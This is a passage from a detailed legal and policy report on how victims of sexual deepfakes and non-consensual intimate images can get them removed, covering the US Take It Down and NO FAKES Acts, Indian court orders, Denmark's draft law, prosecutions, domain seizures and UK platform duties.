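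Critics doubt the exceptions will protect anyone in practice. Mullin (2026) argued in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that the bill would make lawful commentary easier to suppress. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, told Roll Call that the bill gives platforms a financial incentive to remove too much and burdens creators with an "unworkable" counter-notice.

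The sponsors reply that they have already dealt with this. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, presents the revised bill's new counter-notice as a protection for free speech. Coons called the result a "real compromise", and YouTube and TikTok, which would have to operate the system, both support the bill.

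The text supports much of the critics' case. A victim can sign her notice electronically, while the person who posted a parody must sign the counter-notice by hand in front of a notary. As under the DMCA, he must also give his address and accept a federal court's jurisdiction. Even then, the platform can refuse to restore the video. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a video is not a digital replica owes only actual damages. It has no similar protection if it reasonably but wrongly believes the video is satire, so deleting the video is safer in the cases that worry the critics.

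The $25,000 penalty for false notices addresses part of this problem. Failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation, which makes the penalty easier to impose than the DMCA's equivalent. But neither penalty will deter a sender who can't be traced.

The objection is much weaker for sexual fakes, which rarely contain any commentary to lose. The problem is that the bill applies the same procedure to a fake nude and a mocking video of a senator. Its origins help explain this, since Blackburn stressed the threat to artists' livelihoods at a 2025 hearing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Holds Hearing on AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act*.

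On 30 September 2026 Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, reports that he asked whether the AI videos that President Trump shares, or satire from The Onion, could break the law. Blackburn answered that the bill targets scams that would be illegal offline, and Coons called it the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz said he was happy to work with her but did not withdraw his objection.

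The bill does not appear to have advanced since. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. If it passes, it will not take effect until 180 days after the president signs it.

### Court orders in Delhi

Indian celebrities already use the courts to get the kind of removal that the NO FAKES Act would provide. India has no publicity statute, but the Delhi High Court has based "personality rights" on the constitutional right to privacy, trademark law and the law against passing off one's goods as someone else's. A judge can grant a temporary order at the first hearing, before the defendant has responded, if the claim looks sound and delay would cause harm that money cannot repair.

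In September 2023 the actor Anil Kapoor obtained a broad order barring named defendants and unknown persons from using his name, voice and image, including through AI. It also required the authorities to have pornographic videos that used his likeness blocked. Two years later the actress Aishwarya Rai Bachchan complained to the court of AI-made sexual images, among other things. The court gave Google 72 hours to take down the web addresses she had listed and gave government departments seven days to have them blocked. Her husband, the actor Abhishek Bachchan, won a similar order. Reuters counted 518 links and posts that the court ordered down for the couple.

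Like a copyright notice, each of these orders lists specific addresses, so it covers only the copies that the plaintiff's lawyers have found. Judges have tried to loosen this limit with "dynamic" orders, which let the plaintiff report new copies without starting another case. The spiritual teacher Sadhguru won one in May 2025, but YouTube went on showing fake adverts about his supposed arrest, and in October the court told Google to use its own technology to stop them. This is only one case, but conditions were about as favourable as they get, since the plaintiff was famous and the company had taken part in the proceedings.

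The court ordered 518 links removed, but nobody seems to have checked systematically how many of them went offline, how quickly, or how many copies reappeared.

The court has also become less willing to hear complaints that haven't first gone to the platforms. In December 2025 it told platforms to treat a suit by the former cricketer Sunil Gavaskar as an ordinary complaint under India's internet rules and to decide on it within seven days. Those rules are a better option for the pupil than a High Court suit, which she probably can't afford, and she doesn't have to be famous to use them. They gave platforms 24 hours to act on a complaint about intimate images, including artificially altered ones, and the government cut that to two hours in February 2026.

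### Denmark's proposal

In 2025, Denmark's government published a draft change to copyright law that would give everyone, famous or not, a right over their likeness. People could object when someone publicly shares a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice without consent, even if the imitation is not used to sell anything. Protection would last until 50 years after death. Parody and satire would generally remain lawful.

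The proposed Danish right is placed in copyright law but has little else in common with copyright. The pupil would not need to own a work or to have taken the photograph, which removes the obstacle that defeats so many DMCA notices. The draft sets no special deadline for platforms and relies on the EU's Digital Services Act instead. Once the imitation is illegal in Denmark, a platform that ignores a well-founded notice risks losing its protection as a host. That is a real risk for a large social network, but the pupil would still not know how many hours she would have to wait, and the picture would not become unlawful in other countries.

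The Danish government planned for the rules to take effect on 31 March 2026. It is unclear whether parliament enacted them in time, so victims should check that they are in force before relying on them. There appear to be no figures on removals under the rules.

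## The US duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours

Section 3 of the Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove an intimate image published without the consent of the person shown. The Danish draft sets no deadline for platforms. The pupil can use the Act against her classmate's fake, and the woman with the selfie can use it against the stranger's. Neither has to own a photograph or show that anybody made money. The Act doesn't help the doctor with the cloned voice because it covers only intimate images and video.

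### Which services and which pictures

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) places the duty on any website, app or online service that serves the public and "primarily provides a forum for user-generated content". It also covers any service that publishes or hosts NCII in the regular course of its business, including a site devoted to stolen or faked nudes, even if the operator picks every picture. Broadband providers and email are exempt, as are services that consist mainly of material the provider has chosen, such as a news site with a comment section.

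The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces section 3 and reads the definition broadly. Its guide for businesses lists messaging and gaming platforms alongside social media. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, think the test applies to each service separately, so a company in another line of business may still run a covered service. Congress also let the FTC enforce section 3 against non-profits, which are normally outside its reach, so a forum run by volunteers has the same 48 hours as Facebook.

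In the case of the woman with the selfie, the Act covers the social network and the forum. It probably doesn't cover the search engine, which mainly links to pages that other people publish, so delisting the forum page still depends on Google's own rule. It's unclear whether the Act covers the forum's web host. ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026), a law firm's guide to the open questions, includes hosting services among those the FTC could decide to treat as covered.

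Congress took its definition of an intimate image from the 2022 law that lets people sue over disclosure. The definition covers only pictures that show uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or a woman's nipple, or sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI points out in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that this excludes fakes that put someone in a bikini. Many of the pictures Grok made at the start of the year were fakes of this kind.

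The Act treats a fake as a "digital forgery" if software made or altered it and a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture of the same individual. This covers both altered photographs and images generated from a typed description, so a woman can request removal even if the fake nude matches no existing picture and she has no sound copyright claim. An obvious cartoon would fail the test. A realistic fake with "made with AI" printed across it is a harder case, because the test applies to the image "as a whole" and Congress did not copy New York's rule that a label is no defence. The woman could argue that section 3 requires the removal of "intimate visual depictions" and never mentions forgeries, but no court seems to have considered the point.

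### The request and the clock

She, or someone she authorises, sends the platform a written request containing:

1. a signature, which can be electronic;
2. enough information to identify and find the image;
3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, with any information that would help the platform to confirm this;
4. contact details for her or her representative.

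The law doesn't require the person requesting removal to swear to anything or provide an identity document. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and no later than 48 hours after it receives the request. If a complete request arrives at 8 p.m. on Friday, the platform has until 8 p.m. on Sunday.

That calculation assumes her request is "valid", which Congress did not define. ZwillGen sees two reasonable readings. A request might be valid once it contains the four items, even if the claim is false. Or it might be valid only if the picture really is NCII, so the platform would have to judge the claim before knowing whether it has a duty.

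On either reading, a platform that wrongly rejects a real victim's request has missed the deadline. The readings give different results when the picture is lawful, for instance when a performer agreed to its publication and somebody else signs the form. The platform then has to delete the performer's picture on the first reading, but may leave it up on the second.

To convict someone under the Act of publishing an intimate image of an adult, prosecutors must show, among other things, that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. Section 3, which creates the removal duty, contains no such conditions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected that the duty therefore covers much more content than the crime does. The lawyers Reddick, Rohol and Currier Stoffel assumed that platforms would have to weigh public concern within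 the 48 hours. The text supports the EFF's reading, unless the word "valid" in Section 3 implies the same conditions.

### Copies

Within the same 48 hours, the platform must also make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". Section 512 has no similar requirement. In the 2024 test on X, reporting one copy of a picture left the others up. If Breeze Liu's 830 links had all been on a single service, she would now need one request for each distinct image instead of one for each link.

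The law leaves unclear how hard a platform must look for copies of a reported image. The FTC tells businesses that they "must find and remove duplicate photos or videos" and that victims need not report them. That is firmer than the statute, which requires only a reasonable effort and covers only "known" copies. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists this duty among the law's uncertain points. Large platforms already use hash matching, so they can meet almost any version of the duty. A small forum without the software could plausibly argue that a manual search was reasonable.

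Pfefferkorn questions whether the duty is constitutional. Federal law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material they find but expressly does not require them to search for it, because a government order to search users' files would raise constitutional problems. A duty to search for copies of a reported nude image comes closer to such an order, though the search is much narrower.

The duty covers only copies that are on the platform when it handles the request. The FTC only suggests that platforms consider hashing to keep the image from being posted again. It also suggests that they share hashes with StopNCII.org, a service that lets participating companies block known images of adults, or with a similar service for minors. The NO FAKES Act would require platforms to block later uploads.

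### What a platform risks

Failure "to reasonably comply" counts as a violation of an FTC rule. The FTC can seek up to $53,088 per violation and ask a court for an order against the platform.

The maximum penalty depends on what the FTC counts as a violation. If X had ignored reports from 25 real women under the Act, as it ignored the 25 nudity reports in the Michigan test, the maximum at one violation per report would be about $1.3 million. The FTC's founding statute also treats each day of a continuing failure as a separate violation, so a single image left up for 30 days past the deadline could cost nearly $1.6 million. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down?* raises the possibility that each impression counts. The maximum for the 150,000 views of the boys' video on Twitter would then be about $8 billion, which no court is likely to award.

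Congress shielded platforms from liability for removing material in good faith when the facts make it "apparent" that somebody published an intimate image unlawfully, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Law firms disagree about how much this covers. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* tells platforms that the protection supports prompt action in close cases. ZwillGen implies that it is most certain in easy cases, because the unlawfulness has to be apparent from the facts. ZwillGen's reading is closer to the words of the statute, but the dispute has little practical effect because Section 230 already shielded good-faith removals. Even before 2025, the poster of a lawful nude had almost no claim against a platform.

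### Compared with a copyright notice

| | DMCA notice | Take It Down Act request |
|---|---|---|
| Who can file | The copyright owner or an agent | The person shown or someone she authorises |
| What she must identify | Her original work and the copy | The intimate image |
| A nude generated from a written description | Usually no valid claim | Covered if she is identifiable and it looks real |
| Sworn statement | Yes, that she may act for the owner | None |
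| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | As soon as possible, 48 hours at most |
| Other copies on the same service | Only those she lists | Reasonable efforts against known identical copies |
| The poster's answer | A counter-notice, after which the host must restore the item unless she sues | None |
| Penalty for a knowingly false request | Damages and legal costs | None in the Act |
| Search engines | Included | Probably not |
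| Her own suit over a refusal | Yes, for infringement | No |
| What the platform risks | Damages to the copyright owner | FTC penalties of up to $53,088 per violation |

The 48-hour rule has no counter-notice process, so a former partner who is willing to give his name can't use one to force a woman into a federal lawsuit to keep the picture down. The platform also has no duty to tell him who complained. Her contact details only need to let the platform reach her, so an email address should be enough.

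A woman who demands removal under the Act instead of copyright law gives up the right to sue the platform if it refuses. That right is almost useless for an unregistered selfie but more useful to a performer who registers her videos. The Act doesn't prevent anyone from sending both kinds of demand. Platforms often forward copyright notices to the poster, so a woman who fears the man who posted the picture has good reason to use the Act first and send a copyright notice only if the platform doesn't respond.

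*Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, published by the National Association of Attorneys General, notes that victims can still sue over fakes under state laws such as New York's. It adds that courts might use the Take It Down Act's definition of a digital forgery to extend the 2022 federal right to sue to fakes. The Act defines a forgery as a type of "intimate visual depiction", the term used in the 2022 law. This gives a victim a better argument than she had before, though a court could still reject it because the body in the picture is not hers.

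### What has happened since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Discord, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of the duty. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened TakeItDown.ftc.gov, where people can report a platform that has ignored a valid request or has no process for receiving one. The FTC says in a video that one report can cover up to five images on the same platform. The agency doesn't have to act on any particular complaint, and the Act sets no deadline for it to act.

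The next day the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. Its staff had found no way for victims to request removal on the companies' sites. According to the FTC's template for the letters (2026), the companies had 48 hours to contact the agency about their plans, though the warning was not a formal finding that they had broken the law.

With these letters, the FTC is testing how far the definition of "covered platform" extends. It quotes both versions of the definition in the template and does not choose between them. A tool that displays its users' results in a public gallery seems to fit. A tool that returns the fake only to the man who ordered it is less clearly publishing anything, and a removal form on such a tool would be useless to a woman who doesn't know that her photo was put through it.

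Most large platforms built their reporting forms in time. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, checked 16 services three times between 12 and 19 May, and by the deadline only Apple's App Store lacked a way to report fake nudes. Apple may think an app store is not a forum for users' posts, but it did not answer Indicator's questions.

The routes vary a good deal:

- X put an option named after the Act behind the heading "Private or non consensual content".
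- Bluesky placed sexual deepfakes under "Adult content" and seemed to offer no route to anyone without an account.
- Reddit's wording was "fake or lookalike pornography".
- Snap's in-app menu had no option for deepfakes.
- Instagram put a small note at the bottom of the reporting screen that led to a separate form.

Indicator found no link for people who were not logged in at five of the 16 companies, although two of the five said they would open one on the day of the deadline. This matters because a woman often learns of a fake on a service she has never joined. In its guide, the FTC says the Act protects people without accounts, and it asks platforms to consider giving them an easy way to file.

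The Act does not require the person shown to be American or to live in the United States, so a British woman in Daisy Dixon's position can reasonably argue that an American platform must accept her request. The platforms' wording may put her off trying, because Instagram's note begins with "in the US" and X's option is named after an American law.

She also has to find the form. Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, found that search results can list these forms below adverts for paid services, some of which do not specialise in sexual deepfakes. Some paid help can leave victims worse off. In October the FTC (2026) sued a company that sold help to victims of sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to release intimate images. The FTC alleges that the company misled victims into believing it would identify the criminals and stop the attacks. A federal court has temporarily halted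 the company's business.

Indicator did not test whether the forms work. X already had a nudity form in 2024, but it got none of the Michigan team's pictures removed. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* warns that the Act's ambiguities leave companies wide latitude over what counts as compliance. A form that nobody staffs would look the same from outside as one that works.

Nobody appears to have measured how often platforms remove what people report under the Act, or how long they take. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have sued any platform under section 3. Its most recent step seems to be a public notice on 23 September, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people to the portal if 48 hours pass without an answer. Omny Miranda Martone, who runs the Sexual Violence Prevention Association, told Axios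 for *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) that the agency might use a high-profile case to show what it expects. Martone thought the most likely trigger would be an "egregious" number of posts on a specialist site like MrDeepFakes.

No one seems to have challenged the removal duty in court. That is a little surprising, since many state social media laws have faced First Amendment suits, as the Congressional Research Service noted in August. But the companies best able to fund a lawsuit mostly welcomed the bill, and a platform that sued now would have to argue publicly for slower removal of fake nudes. A challenge is more likely to come from a company defending itself against the FTC's first case.

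### Whether platforms will delete too much

Pfefferkorn expects platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never" under the Act. They have little time and face large fines for leaving a picture up, while the law protects them if they delete the wrong one. The Act gives people no right to appeal the removal of their posts and sets no penalty for false requests. EFF and eleven other groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Authors Guild, raised similar concerns with the Senate while the bill was pending. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes the House for skipping any real work on the text. The House passed the bill in April 2025 by 409 votes to 2.

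Sex workers are the most at risk from false complaints. A moderator should be able to reject a false complaint about a newspaper article quickly, because the article contains no nude image. A consensual video meets every criterion in the Act that a moderator can check by looking, so the only remaining question is whether the performer agreed, which the moderator can't see. A harasser could claim to be the performer or to act for her, and she would have no procedure for getting the video restored. Pfefferkorn also worries that opponents of trans people may report pictures of them in bad faith.

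The danger to political speech comes largely from the people in power. Donald Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the bill for himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". Most mockery of him contains no nudity, and neither did an AI-made advert described by Axios, in which Representative Thomas Massie checks into a hotel with two congresswomen. Requests to remove such pictures should fail under the statute. But critics doubt that the FTC will be even-handed. Techdirt reports that in June 2026 the agency sued a transgender health non-profit, a month after a federal court found its investigation of the group unconstitutional. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that she expects platforms close to the administration, above all X, to face few consequences whatever they do, while others hurry to appear compliant.

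Supporters focus on the images that stay up. Martone complained to Axios that platforms don't explain their decisions and may leave too many posts online. The Senate sponsors, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, presented the bill as narrowly drawn because a fake has to look real to a reasonable person. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group, briefed the FTC before the deadline. Its *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) treats firm enforcement as the measure of success and does not discuss wrongful removals. NCOSE also campaigns against pornography in general, which is one reason sex workers distrust the coalition behind the law.

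Some people see both a risk of misuse and a benefit to victims. Indicator's *The real problem with the Take It Down Act* predicts that people will weaponise the law, but says it may be "our best shot" against deepfake nudes. Pfefferkorn says the duty could do a lot of good. Her research on AI-made abuse found that victims dread having the pictures appear whenever someone looks them up.

The two sides disagree partly about how likely the FTC is to punish a platform. Suppose a platform cares only about money and a lawful post is worth one dollar to it. Let *q* be the chance that a reported picture is unlawful and *r* the chance that the FTC fines the platform $53,088 for leaving an unlawful one up. Deleting the picture costs (1 − *q*) dollars on average, and leaving it up costs *q* × *r* × 53,088. If *r* is one in a thousand, the platform should delete whenever *q* is above about 2%, as Pfefferkorn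 predicts. If *r* is one in a million, it should delete only when *q* is above about 95%, so pictures of victims with good but unproven claims stay up. If the FTC favours some companies, some platforms can delete too many lawful pictures while others leave too many unlawful ones up.

The dollar figure is invented, and companies also care about their reputations and the cost of moderators. Still, the calculation shows why the lack of FTC cases matters to both sides. Platforms have so far had to guess *r*.

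The evidence on whether platforms will remove too much or too little under the Act comes from other laws and earlier years. The best evidence for over-removal is the record of copyright notices. Google delisted press articles because of false complaints, and X deleted 25 nudes after copyright complaints in the names of invented owners, even though false claimants risk perjury charges or damages under the DMCA. They face no such penalties under the Act. The evidence for under-removal is that X left nudity reports unanswered and victims described little action on other platforms. At the time, platforms faced almost no penalty for ignoring a nudity report. This evidence shows how badly they treated victims without a legal duty, but not whether the Act's duty is strong enough to change that.

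An appeal would address much of the critics' objection with little burden on victims. The platform could tell the poster that it has removed the picture, without naming the person who complained, and ask for evidence of consent. The picture would stay down in the meantime. A performer could usually show a contract or a verified account, which an anonymous harasser would not have. The Act already allows platforms to offer appeals, and Pfefferkorn has asked them to disclose whether they do and how many removal requests they refuse.

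### What the duty does not reach

The FTC treats messaging services as covered by the 48-hour rule, and Congress wrote no exception for encryption. On an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and recipients can read a message, so the company can't look at a reported picture or search for copies unless someone in the chat passes the picture on. It is also unclear whether a picture sent to a small group has been "published". A service might reasonably comply by closing the sender's account. But victims are usually not in the group, and they can't tell the service where to find an image they have never seen. Indicator notes that many fake nudes circulate as disappearing messages in private groups that victims can't enter.

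**Edited copies and new fakes.** The duty to search for duplicates covers only identical copies, so the Act does not oblige a platform to remove a cropped or mirrored version that nobody has reported. A new fake made from the same selfie also needs a new request, and each request gives the platform another 48 hours. Pfefferkorn points out that image generators can produce variants quickly, while the victim has to find and report each one.

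**Sites that ignore American law.** The Act plainly covers a site that exists to host sexual deepfakes, but the FTC can do little if the operator ignores its letter and has no American office, bank account or known name. It would have difficulty collecting a civil penalty from the deepfake site with hosting records pointing to Belize, for example. Federal prosecutors, however, can seize a domain name registered in the United States without the operator's cooperation, and in 2026 they used the Act's criminal provisions to take two deepfake sites offline.

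## Criminal offences, arrests and site seizures

Criminal law punishes people, and most criminal cases don't remove the images. The two sites that prosecutors took offline under the Take It Down Act, CFake and SOCFake, are exceptions. A criminal case brings an image down only if the authorities seize the site, a court orders someone to delete the image, or the poster or platform deletes it out of fear. The woman with the selfie can report the stranger to the police, but they decide whether to investigate, and a prosecutor decides whether to charge him. The fake can stay up throughout, so she still has to send her own removal requests.

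### What the Take It Down Act makes a crime

Since 19 May 2025 it has been a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images of an identifiable person online. NCOSE points out that the criminal provisions took effect immediately, a year before the platforms' removal duty. Congress set different tests for adults and minors, and those for sexual deepfakes are as follows.

| | Adult | Minor |
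|---|---|---|
| Consent | She did not consent to publication | Not part of the test |
| Earlier exposure | She did not voluntarily expose what the image shows in a public or commercial setting | Not part of the test |
| Public concern | The image is not a matter of public concern | Not part of the test |
| Harm or purpose | The poster meant to cause harm, or did cause it | The poster meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse anyone sexually |
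| Maximum sentence for publishing | 2 years | 3 years |
| Maximum sentence for threatening to publish | 18 months | 30 months |

The rules for real images are similar. For a real image of an adult, the prosecution must prove that the poster knew or should have known that the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Threatening to publish such an image carries the same maximum penalty as publishing it.

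A man who posts fakes of an actress and calls himself an admirer can still be guilty if the posts harm her, and psychological harm counts. In the case of the pupil and her classmate, prosecutors don't have to prove harm, but they do have to prove the classmate's purpose. Posting the picture so that the school would laugh at her should be enough.

The Act does not make it a crime to create a fake and keep it private, to ask someone else to make one, or to write a guide to making them. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025 in a 4chan community that makes and trades sexual deepfakes. People who explained the software and shared the files wrote only 1.3% of the posts, but of 71 users who went on to post fakes, 40 had previously exchanged posts with one of these people. Those 40 may have been keen enough to learn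 anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many fakes a law against teaching would prevent.

### The first prosecutions

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026 and is believed to be the first person convicted under the Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. He sent one woman's co-workers AI-made videos showing her in sex acts with her father. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual images and posted more than 700 images to a site devoted to child sexual abuse.

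In September a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). His sentence is a poor guide to the punishment for posting a sexual deepfake, because he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of children, and only the last weeks of his campaign came after the Act became law. Someone who only posts a sexual deepfake of an adult faces at most two years on each charge.

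The case also shows how slowly the police can move. Local officers charged Strahler with misdemeanours in January 2025, but he continued the harassment after his release and they charged him again in April. In June more women came forward, and the FBI took over. The arrest did stop the harassment, though. Much of it had reached the women and their families by phone and text, so they had no platform to ask for its removal.

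In May 2026 federal agents arrested two men accused of publishing sexual deepfakes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, posted at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, which drew millions of views. It alleges that Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas, posted about 113 albums depicting some 50 women, which drew nearly a million views. Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026) gives a lower figure for Shannon, at least 240 albums. Hernandez's alleged victims included women who were not public figures, some of whom, according to Fortune, were recent high school graduates. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

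Prosecutors counted only albums posted since 19 May 2025, because publishing them before that date was not a crime under the Act. Shannon and Hernandez therefore allegedly kept posting for a full year after it became one. The Justice Department did not mention removing the albums in its announcement. Fortune reports that two teenage boys received probation in another deepfake case in March. Probation is also a more likely outcome than prison for the pupil's classmate.

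### Seizing a site's address

A conviction under the Act lets the government confiscate property used to commit the crime, including a website's domain name. In June 2026 federal authorities used this power for the first time, against CFake.com and SOCFake.com. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, with 4 million views a month. In the site's terms, the operators told any unhappy celebrity to contact them, then asked why she felt disadvantaged when "practically every female celebrity in the world" was on it.

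The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes how the case developed. Italian police told American investigators about the site, and the Americans gathered evidence and shared it with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. French police arrested a man in Nice on 10 June and seized cryptocurrency. A judge in New Jersey found probable cause to believe that the operators were using the domains to violate the Take It Down Act, and issued a warrant to seize them. TechSpot reports that investigators had interviewed one of the women in February and that she described psychological harm. Her account would help prove the harm that the crime requires when the victim is an adult.

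A warrant of this kind works even if nobody has found the operator or the server. VeriSign, a company in Virginia, runs the registry for every address that ends in .com, so it can redirect a seized address to a police notice. The files stay on the server and can return at another address, perhaps one ending in a country code that no American company controls.

Two more rounds of seizures followed. In September the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized 12 domains that sold sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, most of them women in public life. *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, 2026) calls this the largest known seizure of celebrity deepfake sites. That is true by number of domains, but CFake alone showed more than ten times as many people. Bragg cited New York's own law, which has covered sexual deepfakes since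 2023. In *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026), he says his office can act on any site that is "accessible from Manhattan", whoever the victim is.

In October the FBI seized two sites that sold stolen and AI-made sexual images of girls. The warrant cited both child abuse law and the Take It Down Act, according to *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* (Johnson, 2026). French police arrested a 25-year-old suspected of running the sites, which American investigators had known about since 2024. The operators claimed that the sites only linked to files stored elsewhere. If so, the seizure removed the links but not the files. Seizing a domain also cannot delete files that buyers already have, such as a collection with images of 315 girls that had sold for $64.90.

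Nobody appears to have published a check on whether material from any of these sites has reappeared. Bragg's office says it will watch for the 12 sites returning under other domains. The French arrests make a relaunch by the same operators less likely, but CFake had 200,000 user accounts, and some users will have saved copies.

#### Companies that keep the sites running

A site can also go offline without a seizure, as MrDeepFakes did after a service provider dropped it. Three researchers, Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale, checked 400 web addresses in February and March 2026 and found 88 sites hosting sexual deepfakes, 38 of them devoted to such material, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). Cloudflare was the most common host, Google the most common supplier of security certificates and adverts, and Proton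 Mail the most common email provider. Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026) reports that the companies' own terms often forbid such uses. Google replied that it could not investigate without the names of the sites.

Losing a provider hurts a site less when the site can easily replace it. Certificates and email accounts, for example, are free in many places. Cloudflare often sits between visitors and a site's server and hides the server's location. If Cloudflare withdrew, the files would remain on the server, but the police and the women shown could more easily find out who was storing them.

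### Images of children

Child sexual abuse material is the one category where criminal law applies to the image itself. Possessing it is a federal crime in the United States, so a company that knows it has such a file has its own reason to delete it, even if no one asks. A platform that learns of such material must also report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). A large platform that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that.

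NCMEC and similar bodies share lists of hashes of known child sexual abuse images, and many companies compare every upload against them. The law doesn't require these checks, but judges have made them easier. In May 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, rejected a complaint from a Dropbox user whose files the company had inspected and passed to the police without a warrant. Kim (2026) explains in *7th Circ. Backs Dropbox's Warrantless Search For Child Porn* that he had agreed to terms that allowed the inspection. Hash lists let many companies block a child's image before anyone sees it on their platforms, whereas a woman who reports a nude of herself usually gets a search for copies only after her request, and only on the platform she contacted.

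These are the strongest rules in the field, but a platform can still fail to follow them, as the two boys accuse Twitter of doing. The boys can sue over Twitter's late report to NCMEC, which an adult could not do, but the law did not get the video removed any sooner.

How much of this applies to an AI-made image depends on whom it shows. Federal law treats a picture as child pornography if someone has altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A realistic fake of the pupil in a sex act meets that definition, even though the body isn't hers. Classmates who keep a copy commit a crime, and a platform that finds it must report it.

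A topless fake of a schoolgirl probably does not meet the federal definition of "sexually explicit conduct," which covers sex acts and the lascivious display of genitals. The Take It Down Act fills part of this gap by including a girl's uncovered nipple in its definition of an intimate image. A classmate who publishes the picture can be prosecuted, and the girl can demand its removal within 48 hours, but keeping it is not a federal crime. Orrick advises platforms to connect the teams that handle the two kinds of report, which would help a pupil who doesn't know which kind of picture she is reporting.

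Prosecutions over images of children who don't exist have a weaker legal footing. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that the government could not prosecute Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, for possessing such images at home. He had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make thousands of realistic sexual images of invented children. Prosecutors relied on a statute against obscene depictions of child abuse that applies even when no real child is depicted. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) traces the ruling to two Supreme Court cases. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the private possession of obscene material at home, and *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down a ban on virtual child pornography.

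The charges of producing and distributing the images still stand. One judge agreed only because precedent required it, and asked the Supreme Court for further guidance, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026). In Ohio, which is outside the Seventh Circuit, a trial judge rejected a similar argument from Cody Prater, and a jury later convicted him of receiving and possessing AI-made abuse images, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Repeat Sex Offender Convicted of Child Exploitation Offenses*.

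*Anderegg* doesn't weaken the pupil's position, since it concerns images that show no particular child. In practice, it means investigators and platforms have to work out whether a realistic face belongs to a real person. Hash lists don't help with this because they don't include newly made images. Medeiros and colleagues cite more than 30,000 reports to NCMEC in 2025 about users trying to generate abuse images of children, so the question will come up often.

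### How Britain and the EU turn a crime into a platform duty

In Britain and the EU, criminal law also helps determine what a platform must remove. In *Synthetic bodies, real harm*, Ravi Naik and Alex Lawrence-Archer of the law firm AWO put online platforms "at the heart" of the rise in deepfake abuse, and both legal systems start from much the same view.

Since January 2024 it has been a crime in England and Wales to share, without consent, an intimate photograph or film that shows or appears to show another person. The basic crime does not require intent to cause harm, so it is easier to prove than the American one. If the sharer meant to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or wanted sexual gratification, the maximum sentence is two years in prison. The definition of an intimate image is broader than the American one because it includes images of people in their underwear. Since February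 2026 it has also been a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask for one.

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the sharing crime is a "priority" offence. Platforms must assess the risk that users will come across such images, take proportionate steps to prevent it, and remove an image swiftly once they know of it. These duties apply even if the person who shared the image has not been convicted or identified. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

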